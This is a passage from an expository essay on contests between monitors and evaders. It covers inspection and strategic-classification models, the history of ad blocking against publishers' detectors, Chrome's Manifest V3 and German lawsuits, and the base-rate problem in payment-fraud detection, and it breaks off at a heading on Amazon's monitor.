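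In small populations, chance eventually ends the cycle because one of the behaviours dies out. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors and found that crime almost always disappeared if the penalty was either very large or barely above the gain from crime. Crime was most likely to take over at penalties between these extremes. This result restores some of the deterrent effect of penalties, but it assumes that people only copy others, so a behaviour nobody uses can never come back. That assumption seems wrong for counter-agents. One developer can revive a method of evasion and share it with thousands of people, so the endless cycle probably describes counter-agents better.

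An inspector can do much better by committing in advance to a random inspection plan. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector who has to spread a limited number of inspections over a longer period, and shows that this commitment makes the other party obey the rules for as long as inspections remain. In the website example, the site would announce that it checks slightly more than 20% of visitors, and then do so. With s = 1, nobody would evade, and the site's average loss per visitor would fall from 1 to about 0.2. But the site would then be running checks that never find anything and would be tempted to stop, so the commitment works only if operators believe the site will keep checking.

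### Raising the pass mark

Many monitors score people instead of looking for rule-breaking, and the people change whatever raises their score. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) provides the standard model of this. Its opening example is a school that learns that children from homes with many books tend to do well, and starts to use the number of books in admissions. Parents can respond by filling the attic with books that nobody reads.

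The model has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Contestant sees the rule and changes those features if acceptance is worth more than the change costs. Jury wants its decisions to be correct for people's original features. It knows the cost of each change, so it can predict Contestant's response to any rule and publish the rule that will work best after that response. As a result, the two sides don't escalate in this model.

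Suppose that people with a true score of 50 or more deserve to pass a test. A pass is worth 1 unit of effort to anybody, and gaming the test takes 0.1 units for each extra point, so people will game for up to 10 extra points. If the pass mark stays at 50, everyone from 40 upwards passes. The monitor's owner therefore raises the mark to 60, which isn't worth the effort for anyone below 50. Every decision is now correct, but qualified people with true scores between 50 and 60 have to game the test to pass. If scores are spread evenly at a density of one person per point, they spend 5 units of effort in total.

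If a counter-agent halves the cost of gaming to 0.05 per point, people will pay for up to 20 extra points, so the mark has to rise to 70. The qualified people who have to pay still spend half a unit each on average, but there are now twice as many of them, so their total cost doubles to 10 units even though each extra point is cheaper. In general, when each point costs k, the total is 1/(2k). At 0.02 per point the mark would have to be 100. If that is the top of the scale and the cost of gaming falls any further, the owner can't set a high enough mark.

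In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define "social burden" as the average cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted. They prove, for a broad class of costs, that whenever an institution becomes more accurate by raising its threshold against gaming, the social burden rises too. The most accurate threshold therefore imposes the greatest burden of any that an institution would have reason to consider. They argue that the right threshold will often lie between that one and the threshold suited to people who don't game.

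The burden also tends to fall unequally. In the example with a mark of 60, a second group might have to pay 0.2 per point, perhaps because they can't get the same tools, so they would buy at most 5 points. Qualified members with scores from 50 to 55 would fail, and those from 55 to 60 would pay twice as much as members of the first group with the same score. Milli and colleagues show that making an institution's rule more robust can widen the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups. This gives some support to the resource view, because people with worse tools lose out even though the institution treats every score alike.

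Whether a strict threshold does good or harm depends partly on whether people can meet it honestly. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can either manipulate the features they are scored on or truly improve. Improving is harder but is likely to raise their scores further. A firm that anticipates gaming sets stricter thresholds, which push some unqualified people to improve because manipulation no longer raises their scores enough to pass.

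The firm in these models has only one tool, its rule for accepting people. In practice, lenders also verify incomes and tax authorities audit returns. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models inspection and scoring together. In its running example, earning a credential lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.6 and inventing assets lowers it by 0.2. An accepted applicant gains 1 and a caught liar loses 1, so being caught leaves an applicant 2 worse off than being accepted. If the lender detects 5% of lies, lying lowers the expected payoff by 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. If it detects 40%, lying lowers the expected payoff by 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. Lying stops being worthwhile when the detection rate times the loss from being caught reaches the amount saved by lying instead of earning the credential (0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4),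 which here happens at 20%.

Penalties deter in this model, unlike in the inspection game, because the lender announces its audits and carries them out. More auditing isn't always better, though, since audits sometimes accuse honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that welfare peaks at the level that just deters gaming. If people differ in how much they would lose when caught, the best policy leaves some gaming. In their model, applicants respond only to the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers harsher penalties and fewer checks than a planner who counts that harm.

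### Lenders and applicants who keep adapting

In the models so far, each institution works out its best rule in advance. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) instead models many lenders and applicants adapting to one another over time. Lenders choose between a medium and a high approval threshold. "Good" applicants, who would repay a loan, either apply as they are or pay to strengthen their application. "Bad" applicants, who would not repay, either fake a stronger application or pay to improve their finances until they could repay. A loan is worth 50 to any applicant. Strengthening an application or improving finances costs 5, and faking costs 1. A lender earns 10 from a borrower who repays and loses 50 on one who doesn't.

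The model uses the replicator dynamics, a set of equations from evolutionary biology. A strategy spreads when it earns more than the average in its population, and shrinks when it earns less. If a share x of the population uses a strategy that earns f, and the average is f̄, then the share changes at the rate x(f − f̄). For lenders this rate is multiplied by r, so when r = 2 they adapt twice as fast as applicants. Nobody has to calculate a best response, because people gradually switch to strategies that are working for others.

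In the baseline case, half of all applicants are good, and lenders with medium standards can't detect faking. Lenders with high standards can, but they also turn down good applicants who haven't strengthened their applications and bad applicants who have improved. Couto and colleagues ran the equations from 8,000 starting points, and every run ended with all lenders using high standards, all good applicants paying to strengthen their applications, and all bad applicants faking.

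Bad applicants never gain by improving, because medium lenders accept fakes too and high lenders reject these applicants either way. Faking therefore spreads, medium lenders lose money, and lenders become strict. Once more than a tenth of lenders are strict, good applicants do better by paying 5 to be sure of a loan worth 50. Strict lenders then lose no good customers, so they have no reason to relax. Lenders end up making no mistakes, but every good applicant pays for something that shouldn't be necessary. This outcome is stable, and it is the one Milli and colleagues warned about.

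A second stable outcome appears if good applicants are common enough, or if a good loan earns enough compared with the loss on a bad one. In it, all lenders stay at the medium threshold, good applicants apply as they are, and bad applicants fake successfully. With the figures above, this outcome requires at least 83% of applicants to be good. The market's starting point then determines which of the two outcomes it reaches.

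The outcome also depends on how fast lenders adapt. Surprisingly, adapting faster can make lenders more likely to end up with the outcome they like least, in which faking succeeds. Couto and colleagues set the share of good applicants at 85% and the profit on a good loan at 20. When lenders and applicants adapted at the same speed, 30% of starting points led to this outcome. When lenders adapted five times as fast, 52% did. The change in speed didn't create or remove any stable outcomes.

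The equations suggest that lenders' speed matters because, early on, many good applicants haven't strengthened their applications, so strict lenders turn away good business. Lenders that adjust quickly respond by relaxing their standards before the good applicants have adapted. Those applicants then have no reason to strengthen their applications, and any lender that became strict again would lose them. Lenders that adjust slowly stay strict long enough for the good applicants to adapt.

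"Gaming prevails" describes this outcome from the lenders' side. With these figures, a lender earns an average of 9.5 per applicant, compared with 17 in the strict outcome, but a good applicant gets 50 instead of 45. Since 85% of applicants are good, most applicants are better off when gaming succeeds.

In this model, retraining only means switching between two thresholds by copying whichever lenders are doing well. Faster lenders switch more quickly, but a medium lender never learns to recognise a fake. Deployed fraud systems are retrained to recognise fakes, so the result does not imply that updating them often is harmful. By contrast, earlier work by Zrnic and colleagues, which Couto and colleagues discuss, found that with a single decision-maker, faster updating lowered the risk for both sides. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) summarises the same work as showing that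 relative speed can determine who effectively leads and who follows. Couto and colleagues think their different result may come from having many lenders instead of one, and regard the role of speed as unresolved.

They tried two remedies. The first was perfect detection. When medium lenders could detect every fake, 96% of starting points led to the best outcome for nearly everyone, with medium thresholds, no extra burden on good applicants and real improvement by bad ones. They acknowledge that perfect detection is unrealistic. The second was recourse, in which strict lenders tell rejected applicants what to change and accept those who really change it.

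With recourse, the market either settled or cycled indefinitely, depending on where it started. From an even mix of strategies, it settled with about 65% of lenders strict, all bad applicants improving, and all good applicants still paying to strengthen their applications. It cycled if most lenders began at the medium threshold and most bad applicants began by improving. With nearly all lenders at medium, faking became the cheaper way to get a loan, and it spread. Some lenders responded by becoming strict, which made improvement worthwhile again. But strict lenders lost good applicants, so lenders relaxed and the cycle restarted. With the figures used, the cycle revolved around a point where 92% of lenders are at medium and 20% of bad applicants fake.

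This cycle is better for most people than the baseline's stable outcome, because good applicants stop paying extra and most bad applicants improve. Adaptation that never settles can therefore produce better results than adaptation that does.

*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses similar mathematics but reaches a different conclusion about coexistence. Nobody games the system in its model. People want accurate predictions, so groups that receive them grow while other groups gradually leave, and the operator retrains the system on whoever remains. With unlimited data and computing power, several groups may be able to coexist, but that state is unstable. If one group grows slightly, the retrained model tends to fit it better, which makes it grow further, until it has taken over. Limited data or computing power can make coexistence stable.

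Even if the operator never retrains, average accuracy rises over time because the people whom the model serves badly leave. An organisation could easily mistake this for an improvement in its monitor. The main difference from Couto and colleagues is that everyone in Saig and Rosenfeld's model benefits from accuracy. A bad applicant for a loan benefits from the lender's mistakes, so their model applies better to recommendation systems than to fraud or credit.

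### Secret rules and random rules

Hardt and colleagues call keeping the rule secret "not a robust solution" to gaming, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from decisions. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) show in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* that secrecy can do harm even while it lasts.

In one model, an institution learns by judging applicants one after another. The applicants can't see the current rule, so they respond to an average of past rules, much as students prepare for last year's admission standards. In the worst case, the institution makes many more mistakes than it would if it published the rule. Depending on the situation, the number of mistakes is multiplied by up to about 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long applicants remember old rules, or by the number of different kinds of people who can make themselves look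 the same. With γ = 0.9, the first factor is 10.

Part of the reason is that an applicant who knows the rule, and knows that no change they could feasibly make would satisfy it, has no reason to change anything. The institution then sees that applicant's true features and can learn from them. An applicant who has to guess the rule may change their features without benefiting, which misleads the institution. These are worst-case results for institutions whose learning method involves no randomness. They undermine the assumption that secrecy can't hurt, but they don't show that it usually does.

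An institution may do better by choosing among several rules at random than by always using one. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) propose that the institution publish the rules and their probabilities, then draw one for each decision. The best mixture can never do worse than the best single rule, because always using one rule also counts as a mixture.

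An institution can discourage gaming by choosing between tests at random. Suppose that a pass is worth 1 and that an unqualified applicant would fail either of two tests without gaming it. Gaming one test costs 0.7, and gaming both costs 1.4. If the institution always uses the first test, the applicant can game it and gain 0.3. If the institution tosses a coin to choose the test, gaming one gives only a half chance of passing, worth 0.5, which is less than the cost. Gaming both also costs more than a pass is worth. The applicant does better to game neither, even though the institution has disclosed everything except the result of the toss.

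Geary and Gouk compared mixtures of two decision trees (simple rules made of yes-or-no questions) with the best single tree on three datasets. At the level of gaming difficulty that favoured it most, the mixture raised accuracy by 13 percentage points on credit card fraud, 8 on consumer credit and 15 on house data. The gains appeared only when gaming was neither too hard nor too easy, because choosing between the trees at random doesn't help if nobody can game either tree or if everyone can game both.

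They also tested secrecy. A hidden single tree sometimes beat the mixture at first, but on the fraud data it lost that advantage once people had pooled about 100 decisions, even though 5% of the reports were false. The mixture kept its advantage, because no number of past decisions reveals the next draw. This difference is important for counter-agents because software used by thousands of people could collect 100 decisions very quickly.

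Random rules can give two people with identical records different answers, which many would call unfair. Geary and Gouk reply that the realistic alternative is a strict fixed rule, which knowingly rejects some qualified people. This is reasonable, though a rejected applicant may find it easier to accept a strict rule than an unlucky draw. The public also has to be able to verify that the institution draws at random. And the institution would have to limit how often people can apply, since an agent could otherwise game one test and keep applying until that test came up.

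### Where the assumptions fail

Most of these models assume that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Milli and colleagues think this unlikely in practice, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) aims to replace these perfectly rational people with more realistic ones. According to *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction*, models in which people respond with some error also give more robust conclusions about whether repeated retraining settles. Counter-agents may make perfect response a better approximation than it was when researchers first criticised it, because software can test hundreds of variations of an application where a person would try two or three.

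The models also treat the cost of gaming as fixed, and usually as known to the institution. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) argues that this cost depends partly on the institution's own earlier decisions. Lax oversight can lower it, and a rule can create a market for services that help people satisfy the rule. In the test example, raising the mark from 50 to 60 gives every qualified person below 60 a reason to pay for help. If this demand attracts a company whose services halve the cost of gaming, the institution has to raise the mark to 70, which creates still more customers. The original model settles in one move because it leaves out this market.

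Institutions can't always find the best rule either. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for some kinds of gaming costs, but prove that for costs in general even a good approximation can be infeasible to compute. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a rule that no small change would improve can be infeasible to find, assuming that two classes of problems are different, as most computer scientists believe. An institution that can't calculate its best rule has to proceed by trial and error, so its contest may resemble the cycles more than Hardt's single round.

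Several of the models give the institution more information than it would have in practice. In the model by Shao and colleagues, the institution learns after every decision whether the applicant was truly qualified. A real lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it can stay too strict for years without noticing.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that each side chooses from a fixed list of moves. Applicants in Couto and colleagues' model can only fake or improve, whereas real adversaries can invent new moves, which is Li's objection to the settlement view. An equilibrium calculated from today's moves may last only until somebody invents another. Some contests may still have a short list of moves, and researchers who modelled ad blocking as a finite set of states thought they had found one.

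## Ad blocking and whether the contest has an end

An ad blocker is a rule-based counter-agent that removes ads from the web pages its user visits. Publishers respond with detectors, small programs in the page that check whether a visitor is blocking ads. This contest has run long enough to test a 2017 prediction that it would not escalate forever.

### Filter lists and detectors

Programs that removed web advertising existed by the late 1990s. The blockers that later became popular were browser extensions. *Agentic AI* (2026) says the early extensions depended on shared filter lists, which contain the known addresses of ads and descriptions of the parts of a page that hold them. If an ad gets past the address rules, the extension can still hide the box that contains it.

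A shared list lets one volunteer's discovery help millions of people, but it needs constant work, because a publisher can defeat a rule by moving an ad to a new address. In *The Future of Ad Blocking*, Storey, Reisman and colleagues (2017) counted about 8,000 updates to EasyList, the main list, during 2015. The updates added about 21,600 rules and removed about 10,000.

As ad blocking spread, publishers began to use scripts that detect it. *Adblocking and Counter-Blocking* (Nithyanand, Khattak and colleagues, 2016) reports finding them on 335 of the 5,000 most popular websites, or 6.7%. The true share was probably higher, because the study covered only scripts shared by more than five sites. A page would include something a blocker normally removes, such as an element named "ads", and then check whether it was still there. The researchers saw only six sites respond openly to a blocker, for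 example by asking the visitor to turn it off. Most of the others may only have been counting visitors who used blockers.

Blockers had already adapted, and three popular extensions could between them block half of the detection scripts that Nithyanand and colleagues found. When Storey and colleagues examined 50 sites with detectors in early 2017, they found 40 different detection methods, with as many as six on one site. They suspected that publishers were writing their own detectors because blockers could now recognise the shared ones. The shift to custom detectors may have been less abrupt than it looks, since Nithyanand and colleagues couldn't have found a detector that only one site used.

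### Four states and three small contests

Storey and colleagues treated ad blocking as a computer security problem. In their model, a user and a publisher are always in one of four states: the ads are visible, the ads are hidden, the publisher has detected the blocker, or the user's software has disabled the detector. Six moves lead from one state to another.

| Current state | Who moves | Move | New state |
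|---|---|---|---|
| Ads visible | User | Installs or improves a blocker | Ads hidden |
| Ads hidden | Publisher | Disguises the ads | Ads visible |
| Ads hidden | Publisher | Adds a detector | Blocker detected |
| Blocker detected | User | Conceals the blocker | Ads hidden |
| Blocker detected | User | Finds and disables the detector | Detector disabled |
| Detector disabled | Publisher | Disguises the detector | Blocker detected |

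Publishers and ad blockers compete over three things: whether the blocker can recognise ads, whether the publisher can detect the blocker, and whether the blocker can disable that detector. Publishers can disguise their detectors, but they can't switch the blocker off, because extensions run with higher privilege than web pages. The browser lets an extension read and change a page's code, but doesn't let the page change the extension.

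The two sides could cycle through a limited number of states forever, so Storey and colleagues also had to show that one side has a lasting advantage in the small contests.

They argue that a blocker can recognise ads because American and European law requires advertising to be recognisable to people. A blocker that looks at a page as a person does, and ignores the code underneath, can use the labels that publishers have to display. They call this perceptual ad blocking. A publisher can easily move an ad to a new address, but changing a label that a whole industry uses requires a new standard.

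The argument that an ad blocker can conceal itself rests on browser extensions having more privileges than the scripts on a page. A detection script can inspect the page only through the browser, so an extension can intercept its queries and return the results it would have got if nothing had been blocked. Malicious programs known as rootkits hide from an operating system in the same way.

### How the prototypes performed

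Storey and colleagues built a tool for each of the user's three moves. The perceptual blocker looked for labels such as the word "Sponsored" and the AdChoices icon, which many advertisers use to mark ads based on people's browsing. It identified all 50 Facebook ads in a test. Facebook had rewritten its pages in August 2016 to make ads hard for filter lists to distinguish from ordinary posts. On 100 news sites, the tool found 208 of 212 ads with the AdChoices icon and raised 3 false alarms. It only highlighted ads, so the researchers could avoid the ethical and legal questions about removing them.

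The labels were less reliable than the tool. In a separate sample of 173 ads on news sites, 107 followed the AdChoices standard, but 37, about a fifth, had no disclosure, so a blocker that relied on labels would have missed them. Storey and colleagues expected this share to fall as the industry matured. Until it does, the blocker's legal advantage depends on how well the law is enforced.

The concealed blocker covered each ad with a blank box and replaced 40 of the browser's functions so that the page's code couldn't find the boxes. It evaded the detectors on all 50 sites that used them. The browser must still download the ads, because the publisher's server could detect missing requests. The method therefore helps people who find ads annoying, but the companies behind the ads can still track them, and pages load no faster.

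The tool for disabling detectors also worked on all 50 sites, but somebody had to study each detector and write a rule to recognise its code. With 40 detectors on 50 sites, this looked like a lot of work, so Storey and colleagues thought concealment was more promising for users. The tool ran as an extension only in Firefox. Chrome didn't let extensions rewrite incoming code, so its users needed a separate program between the browser and the internet.

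### Fooling a blocker that looks at the page

Storey and colleagues considered several ways a publisher could try to make ads that people recognise but software doesn't. The publisher could change the size of its ads, turn the ad label into a blurry image, or put "Sponsored" in every post and grey it out in the ordinary ones. It could also disguise where links lead, so that the blocker has to click on an ad to identify it, and then accuse the blocker of click fraud.

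They had defences against each of these, such as software that reads text in images. They also pointed out that a publisher that can't tell who is blocking ads has to make such changes for everyone. People without a blocker would get a more confusing page, and blind visitors would lose labels that their screen readers could read aloud.

Blockers that recognise ads with a trained image classifier have a more serious weakness. Changes too slight for a person to notice can make the classifier mislabel an image. A publisher could install the blocker and test such changes on an ad until one worked. The altered ad would still comply with the law, because people could recognise it as easily as before.

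This contest has mostly been confined to research, since the leading blockers still use filter lists. Their continued use of lists counts partly against the prediction, because Storey and colleagues had hoped to replace the endless work of maintaining lists with a sturdier method.

### Who controls the browser

Storey and colleagues assumed that the user has complete control of the browser. They acknowledged that a browser maker funded by advertising might not welcome ad blockers, but expected at least some makers to allow them as long as users wanted them. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, makes Chrome, the most widely used browser.

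Google has used that position in two ways. According to *Agentic AI*, Chrome began filtering out ads that break an industry coalition's standards in 2019, even for people with no blocker. Google also changed what extensions can do by introducing a specification called Manifest V3. Under the older Manifest V2, a blocker could inspect every request as the browser made it and decide what to do. Under V3, it has to give Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome checks requests against it. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) reports a limit of 30,000 rules per extension.

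Google's stated reasons were security, privacy and speed. These reasons have some merit, because an extension that can read all of a browser's traffic can also steal data from it, and some had done so. Grush (2026), in *Chrome's new rules ruined ad blockers*, suspects that Google also wanted to limit what extensions could do. Google may have had both motives, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each one counted.

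Google made the change over several years. According to its *Manifest V2 support timeline*, the Chrome store stopped accepting new public V2 extensions in January 2022, and Chrome had disabled the existing ones for all users by July 2025. *Chrome users are losing their best ad-blocker* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that some people kept them running with hidden settings, which Google began to remove in June 2026. Google removed the last V2 extensions from the store on 31 August 2026. CyberInsider (2026) confirmed that they included uBlock Origin, one of the most popular ad blockers.

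*Privacy vs. Profit* tested whether the V3 versions of ad blockers work less well than the V2 versions. In November 2024 its researchers opened 114 websites in parallel copies of Chrome, one with no blocker and the others with the V2 or V3 version of Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands or uBlock Origin. They repeated this ten times and counted the ads and trackers that each blocker stopped. On average, the V3 versions blocked 0.04 fewer ads per site and 1.6 more trackers, but neither difference was statistically significant. Pages did look slightly worse with the V3 versions, which left visible gaps in 14 of 100 comparisons where the V2 version left none. The reverse happened twice.

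This is good evidence that V3 didn't break ad blocking on ordinary sites. But the researchers counted mainly display ads, so they may have missed video advertising. They also left out sites that took measures against blockers. A rule list fixed in advance is most likely to be a handicap where a publisher changes its methods often and the blocker has to respond.

Makers of ad blockers had also worked hard to adapt, and Google raised some of its limits after they complained. Microsoft is dropping V2 from its Edge browser. It counted only 58 V2 extensions still in meaningful use there, and all but three had a V3 version (Microsoft, 2026). It says that extensions, including ad blockers, have moved to V3 without losing functions. Microsoft, like Google, sells advertising, but its claim is consistent with the measurements.

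Google didn't end ad blocking, at least on ordinary sites, but it gained the power to set the terms on which blockers and sites compete next. Storey and colleagues were right about how much privilege matters but overestimated how much of it users hold. An extension has higher privilege than a web page, the browser has higher privilege than the extension, and their model doesn't account for a browser maker with its own interest in the result.

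People can still change browsers. Keverenge (2026), in *Chrome's ad-blocking champion gets one last update before the curtain falls*, reports that Firefox still offers the full uBlock Origin and that Brave now distributes it directly. This confirms the expectation that some browser makers would keep allowing blockers. These alternatives limit how far Google can restrict blockers, but only to the extent that people are willing to leave Chrome over ads. Disputes over AI browsers are also about who controls the software between a person and a website.

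### When the publisher controls the delivery

YouTube, which Google also owns, has used detection and appears to have tried disguise. In 2023 it began refusing to play videos for some viewers after detecting their ad blockers. In 2024, developers of blocking tools reported that YouTube was testing ads that its servers insert into the video before sending it. A filter list can't cancel the request for such an ad, because the ad and the video arrive together.

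A perceptual blocker might still recognise the ad and cover it with a blank screen. But the server can hold back the rest of the video until the ad's time is up, so the viewer would still wait 30 seconds. Controlling the browser doesn't let the user skip this wait, because the rest of the video is still on the publisher's server.

Any publisher could do something similar. Storey and colleagues mention making visitors watch a video ad and answer questions about it before reading an article. They thought competition had prevented this, since readers could go to another site. Unlike a small news site, YouTube has few close substitutes, which probably explains why it could press harder against ad blocking.

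### Paying to get through

An ad blocker's maker can also make a deal with publishers. The German company eyeo, which makes Adblock Plus, runs a programme called Acceptable Ads. The Free Software Foundation Europe, or FSFE (2025), explains that advertisers can get their ads exempted from blocking if they meet eyeo's standards, disclose their annual turnover and pay a fee. Adblock Plus users see those ads unless they choose to block all ads. Only large publishers pay the fee. Digiday's *What Axel Springer’s loss in ad-blocking suit means for UK publishers* describes these as publishers with over 10 million monthly impressions.

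Suppose that people who use the blocker view a million of a publisher's pages each month, and that ordinary ads would earn $5 per thousand pages while plain ads that meet the standards earn $2. The publisher would receive $5,000 a month from these readers without a blocker, but receives nothing if all ads are blocked. If it joins the programme, it receives $2,000 before the fee, so it gains from joining at any monthly fee below that.

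Whether this bargain is fair depends on where the comparison starts. A publisher that starts from $5,000 sees eyeo as causing a loss and then charging to reduce it. The publisher Axel Springer accused eyeo of targeted obstruction and an aggressive business practice. Eyeo starts from zero because, in its view, readers are entitled to block everything, so the programme gives publishers $2,000 they would not otherwise have. In *German court decision*, eyeo says that no publisher should be able to dictate users' browser settings or force them to download content.

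The reply seems right about the reader's entitlement, but it doesn't fully answer a separate criticism, that eyeo takes money from the companies whose ads its users installed the software to avoid. That gives eyeo a reason to accept more ads than its users would like. Users can opt out, but people often keep the default settings. Rival blockers that sell no exceptions, such as uBlock Origin, are a better safeguard, because eyeo would lose users to them if it let through too many ads. Anything that makes these rivals harder to install weakens the safeguard.

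Even so, Acceptable Ads comes close to the kind of settlement some people expect these contests to reach. Although eyeo could still block all ads and publishers could still add detectors, those who joined the programme found it better to stop. The contest continues for users who want no ads at all and publishers who won't pay.

### The German court cases

German publishers tried for years to have Adblock Plus declared unlawful. ITPro's *AdBlock Plus survives scrap in German court* reports that the newspapers Die Zeit and Handelsblatt lost an early case in Hamburg, where they argued that the software was anti-competitive. Springer then lost in Cologne. Digiday reported that the appeal judges there agreed that blocking was legal but ordered eyeo, the software's maker, to put Springer on its list of exceptions for free.

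That partial victory didn't last, and the attempt to ban blockers under competition law finally failed in 2018, according to heise online's *Copyright*. *Agentic AI* concludes that the courts had by then accepted both blocking and charging for exceptions, which gave the Acceptable Ads bargain a legal basis.

Springer turned to copyright. It argues that a web page is a computer program and that a blocker changes it without authorisation. When someone visits a site, the browser receives a file and builds temporary structures from it in memory, including a tree of everything on the page. The blocker changes these structures but not the original file. A Hamburg appeal court ruled in 2023 that the blocker therefore influenced only how the program ran and did not alter its substance.

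On 31 July 2025 Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, partly overturned that ruling and sent the case back. Its judgment, *Werbeblocker IV* (2025), criticises the Hamburg court for not specifying what the protected program was. The Hamburg court had also contradicted itself by finding both that the blocker only affected how the program ran and that it changed code. And it had ignored Springer's argument that code the browser generates from the page might be protected too.

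The federal judges did not find that ad blocking infringes copyright. They cited a 2024 European ruling that copyright protects the text of a program's code but not what the program does, which may well help eyeo. *To block or not to block, that is the question* (2025), a post on the law blog The IPKat, sets out several defences that the Hamburg court will have to consider if it finds an infringement. For example, a publisher that puts a page online for anyone to read may have implicitly consented to the copies needed to display it, even if a blocker alters the display.

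The case matters beyond Adblock Plus. A reader commenting on the blog's analysis asked whether browsers and even screens would infringe too, since they also let people change how a page looks. A ruling for Springer could give publishers a victory that detectors and disguises never did. In the United States, Storey and colleagues thought that claims under contract, computer-abuse and copyright law would probably fail. The one opening they saw for publishers was the ban on getting round an effective technical lock on a copyrighted work. A publisher that encrypted its articles might have a case under that ban, but covering them with a pop-up would not be enough.

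### Spoiling the data

The AdNauseam extension hides ads like other blockers, but it also clicks on them in the background to make advertising companies believe that the user did. If a person really clicks on 2 ads a month and the extension clicks on 500, only 0.4% of the recorded clicks reflect any interest, so a profile built from them is nearly worthless.

This move isn't in the four-state model either. An ordinary blocker can keep an ad from the user whether or not anybody notices, but AdNauseam works only if its clicks are accepted as genuine. Advertising companies already look for false clicks, because criminals use them to collect payment for ads that nobody saw. If a company recognises AdNauseam's clicks, it can discard them and rely on whatever else it knows about the person.

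Undetected false clicks also cost money to advertisers that pay by the click, and that money goes to the publisher and the advertising network. So the extension can enrich the companies it is meant to resist, at the expense of advertisers that may have done nothing objectionable. Its defenders can reply that advertisers fund the tracking and will reconsider only if they lose money. But losses large enough to change their minds would require far more users than the extension has ever had.

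Google removed AdNauseam from the Chrome store in 2017, years before it removed uBlock Origin. Google decided whether Chrome users could easily install the extension, and it also ran the largest advertising business that the extension's false clicks were disrupting.

### What blocking costs publishers and other readers

Nithyanand and colleagues cite an estimate that 198 million people used ad blockers and that publishers lost $22 billion as a result, or about $111 per user. Such estimates are probably too high if they assume that blocked ads would have earned as much as other ads, because people who install blockers may be less likely to respond to advertising.

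Facebook's experience is more direct evidence that blocking costs money. After it disguised its ads in 2016, its desktop advertising revenue grew by 22%, or about $1 billion a year, even though people were using desktops less. Storey and colleagues say the disguise contributed to this growth, but they don't separate its effect from other causes. Few publishers could expect the same result, because Facebook sells and delivers its own ads and can redesign its pages at will.

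Blockers also make mistakes. In 2016 a faulty entry in a filter list hid some editorial content on one of Springer's sites, and the error became part of Springer's lawsuit. Readers who don't block ads may face more ads or paywalls if publishers try to recover their losses. But they also benefit from Chrome's built-in filter, which removes the most intrusive ads and might not exist if so many people had not installed blockers.

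### What has ended

Many people still block ads. *Privacy vs. Profit* cites a compilation of statistics, published in 2024, that puts the share at 31.5% of internet users worldwide. Storey and colleagues cited an industry report that put the rate at 11% in 2016 and a survey of 11 countries that found 26% of devices blocking ads in 2015. These figures count different things, so they don't show that blocking has tripled, but they make it unlikely that publishers have won.

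Storey and colleagues were right that the contest wouldn't keep getting more technically sophisticated forever. Simple filter lists still work on ordinary websites, and many publishers apparently find it cheaper to lose some advertising revenue than to drive readers away with stronger measures. Acceptable Ads ended the contest for some other publishers. German publishers can no longer use competition law to stop blockers, but they might still be able to use copyright law.

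People still have to maintain the lists, and the contest continues on sites such as YouTube, where the publisher has a lot to gain and viewers have few alternatives. The 2017 model also included only users and publishers. Google could change the contest from outside by changing the browser, and no improvement to an extension can prevent that. Users' main remaining protection is that they can switch to a browser whose maker depends less on advertising.

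## Fraud detection and whether a monitor can keep up

Banks can't end their contest with card thieves by making a deal, the way Eyeo and some publishers did, so a payment-fraud monitor has to keep working for as long as people steal. Whether it keeps up depends on how much fraud gets through and how many honest customers the bank blocks.

### From a payment to an alarm

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of a fraud detection system. The system combines the facts of a payment, such as the amount, the brand of card and the merchant's country, with figures calculated from the history of the card or the shop's terminal. Those figures might show that the amount is ten times what the customer normally spends. Rules written by people and a trained model then assess the payment, and together they pick out the most likely frauds for investigators.

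The model usually produces a risk score, which the bank can treat as the probability of fraud. If the score is above a threshold, the bank refuses the payment, delays it or asks the customer for more proof. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also stops more honest customers. Investigators can review only a tiny share of payments, so software makes nearly all of these decisions alone.

The bank often learns whether it was right only weeks later, when a customer notices a strange payment and complains. Victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise what has happened, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body. A payment recorded as honest may therefore be a fraud that nobody has reported yet. This is most likely for recent payments, which are the ones that would reveal a new method. If the bank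 refuses a payment outright, it may never find out whether the customer was honest.

False alarms outnumber correct ones mainly because fraud is so rare. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, people made about 111 billion payments in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area (the EU plus a few neighbours). About 17 million of those payments, or one in 6,500, were fraudulent. The rate was higher for remote payments, which are mostly online.

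Suppose a monitor catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 honest payments. The table applies these invented figures to the European fraud rates.

| Per million payments | All card payments | Remote card payments |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 154 | 680 |
| Frauds caught | 139 | 612 |
| Honest payments flagged | 1,000 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 88% | 62% |

This monitor correctly clears 99.9% of honest payments, but most of the people it stops are honest. For half its alarms to be correct across all card payments, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 7,200 honest payments. Focusing on remote payments helps because fraud is more common there, but most alarms are still false.

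### How Amazon's monitor adapts

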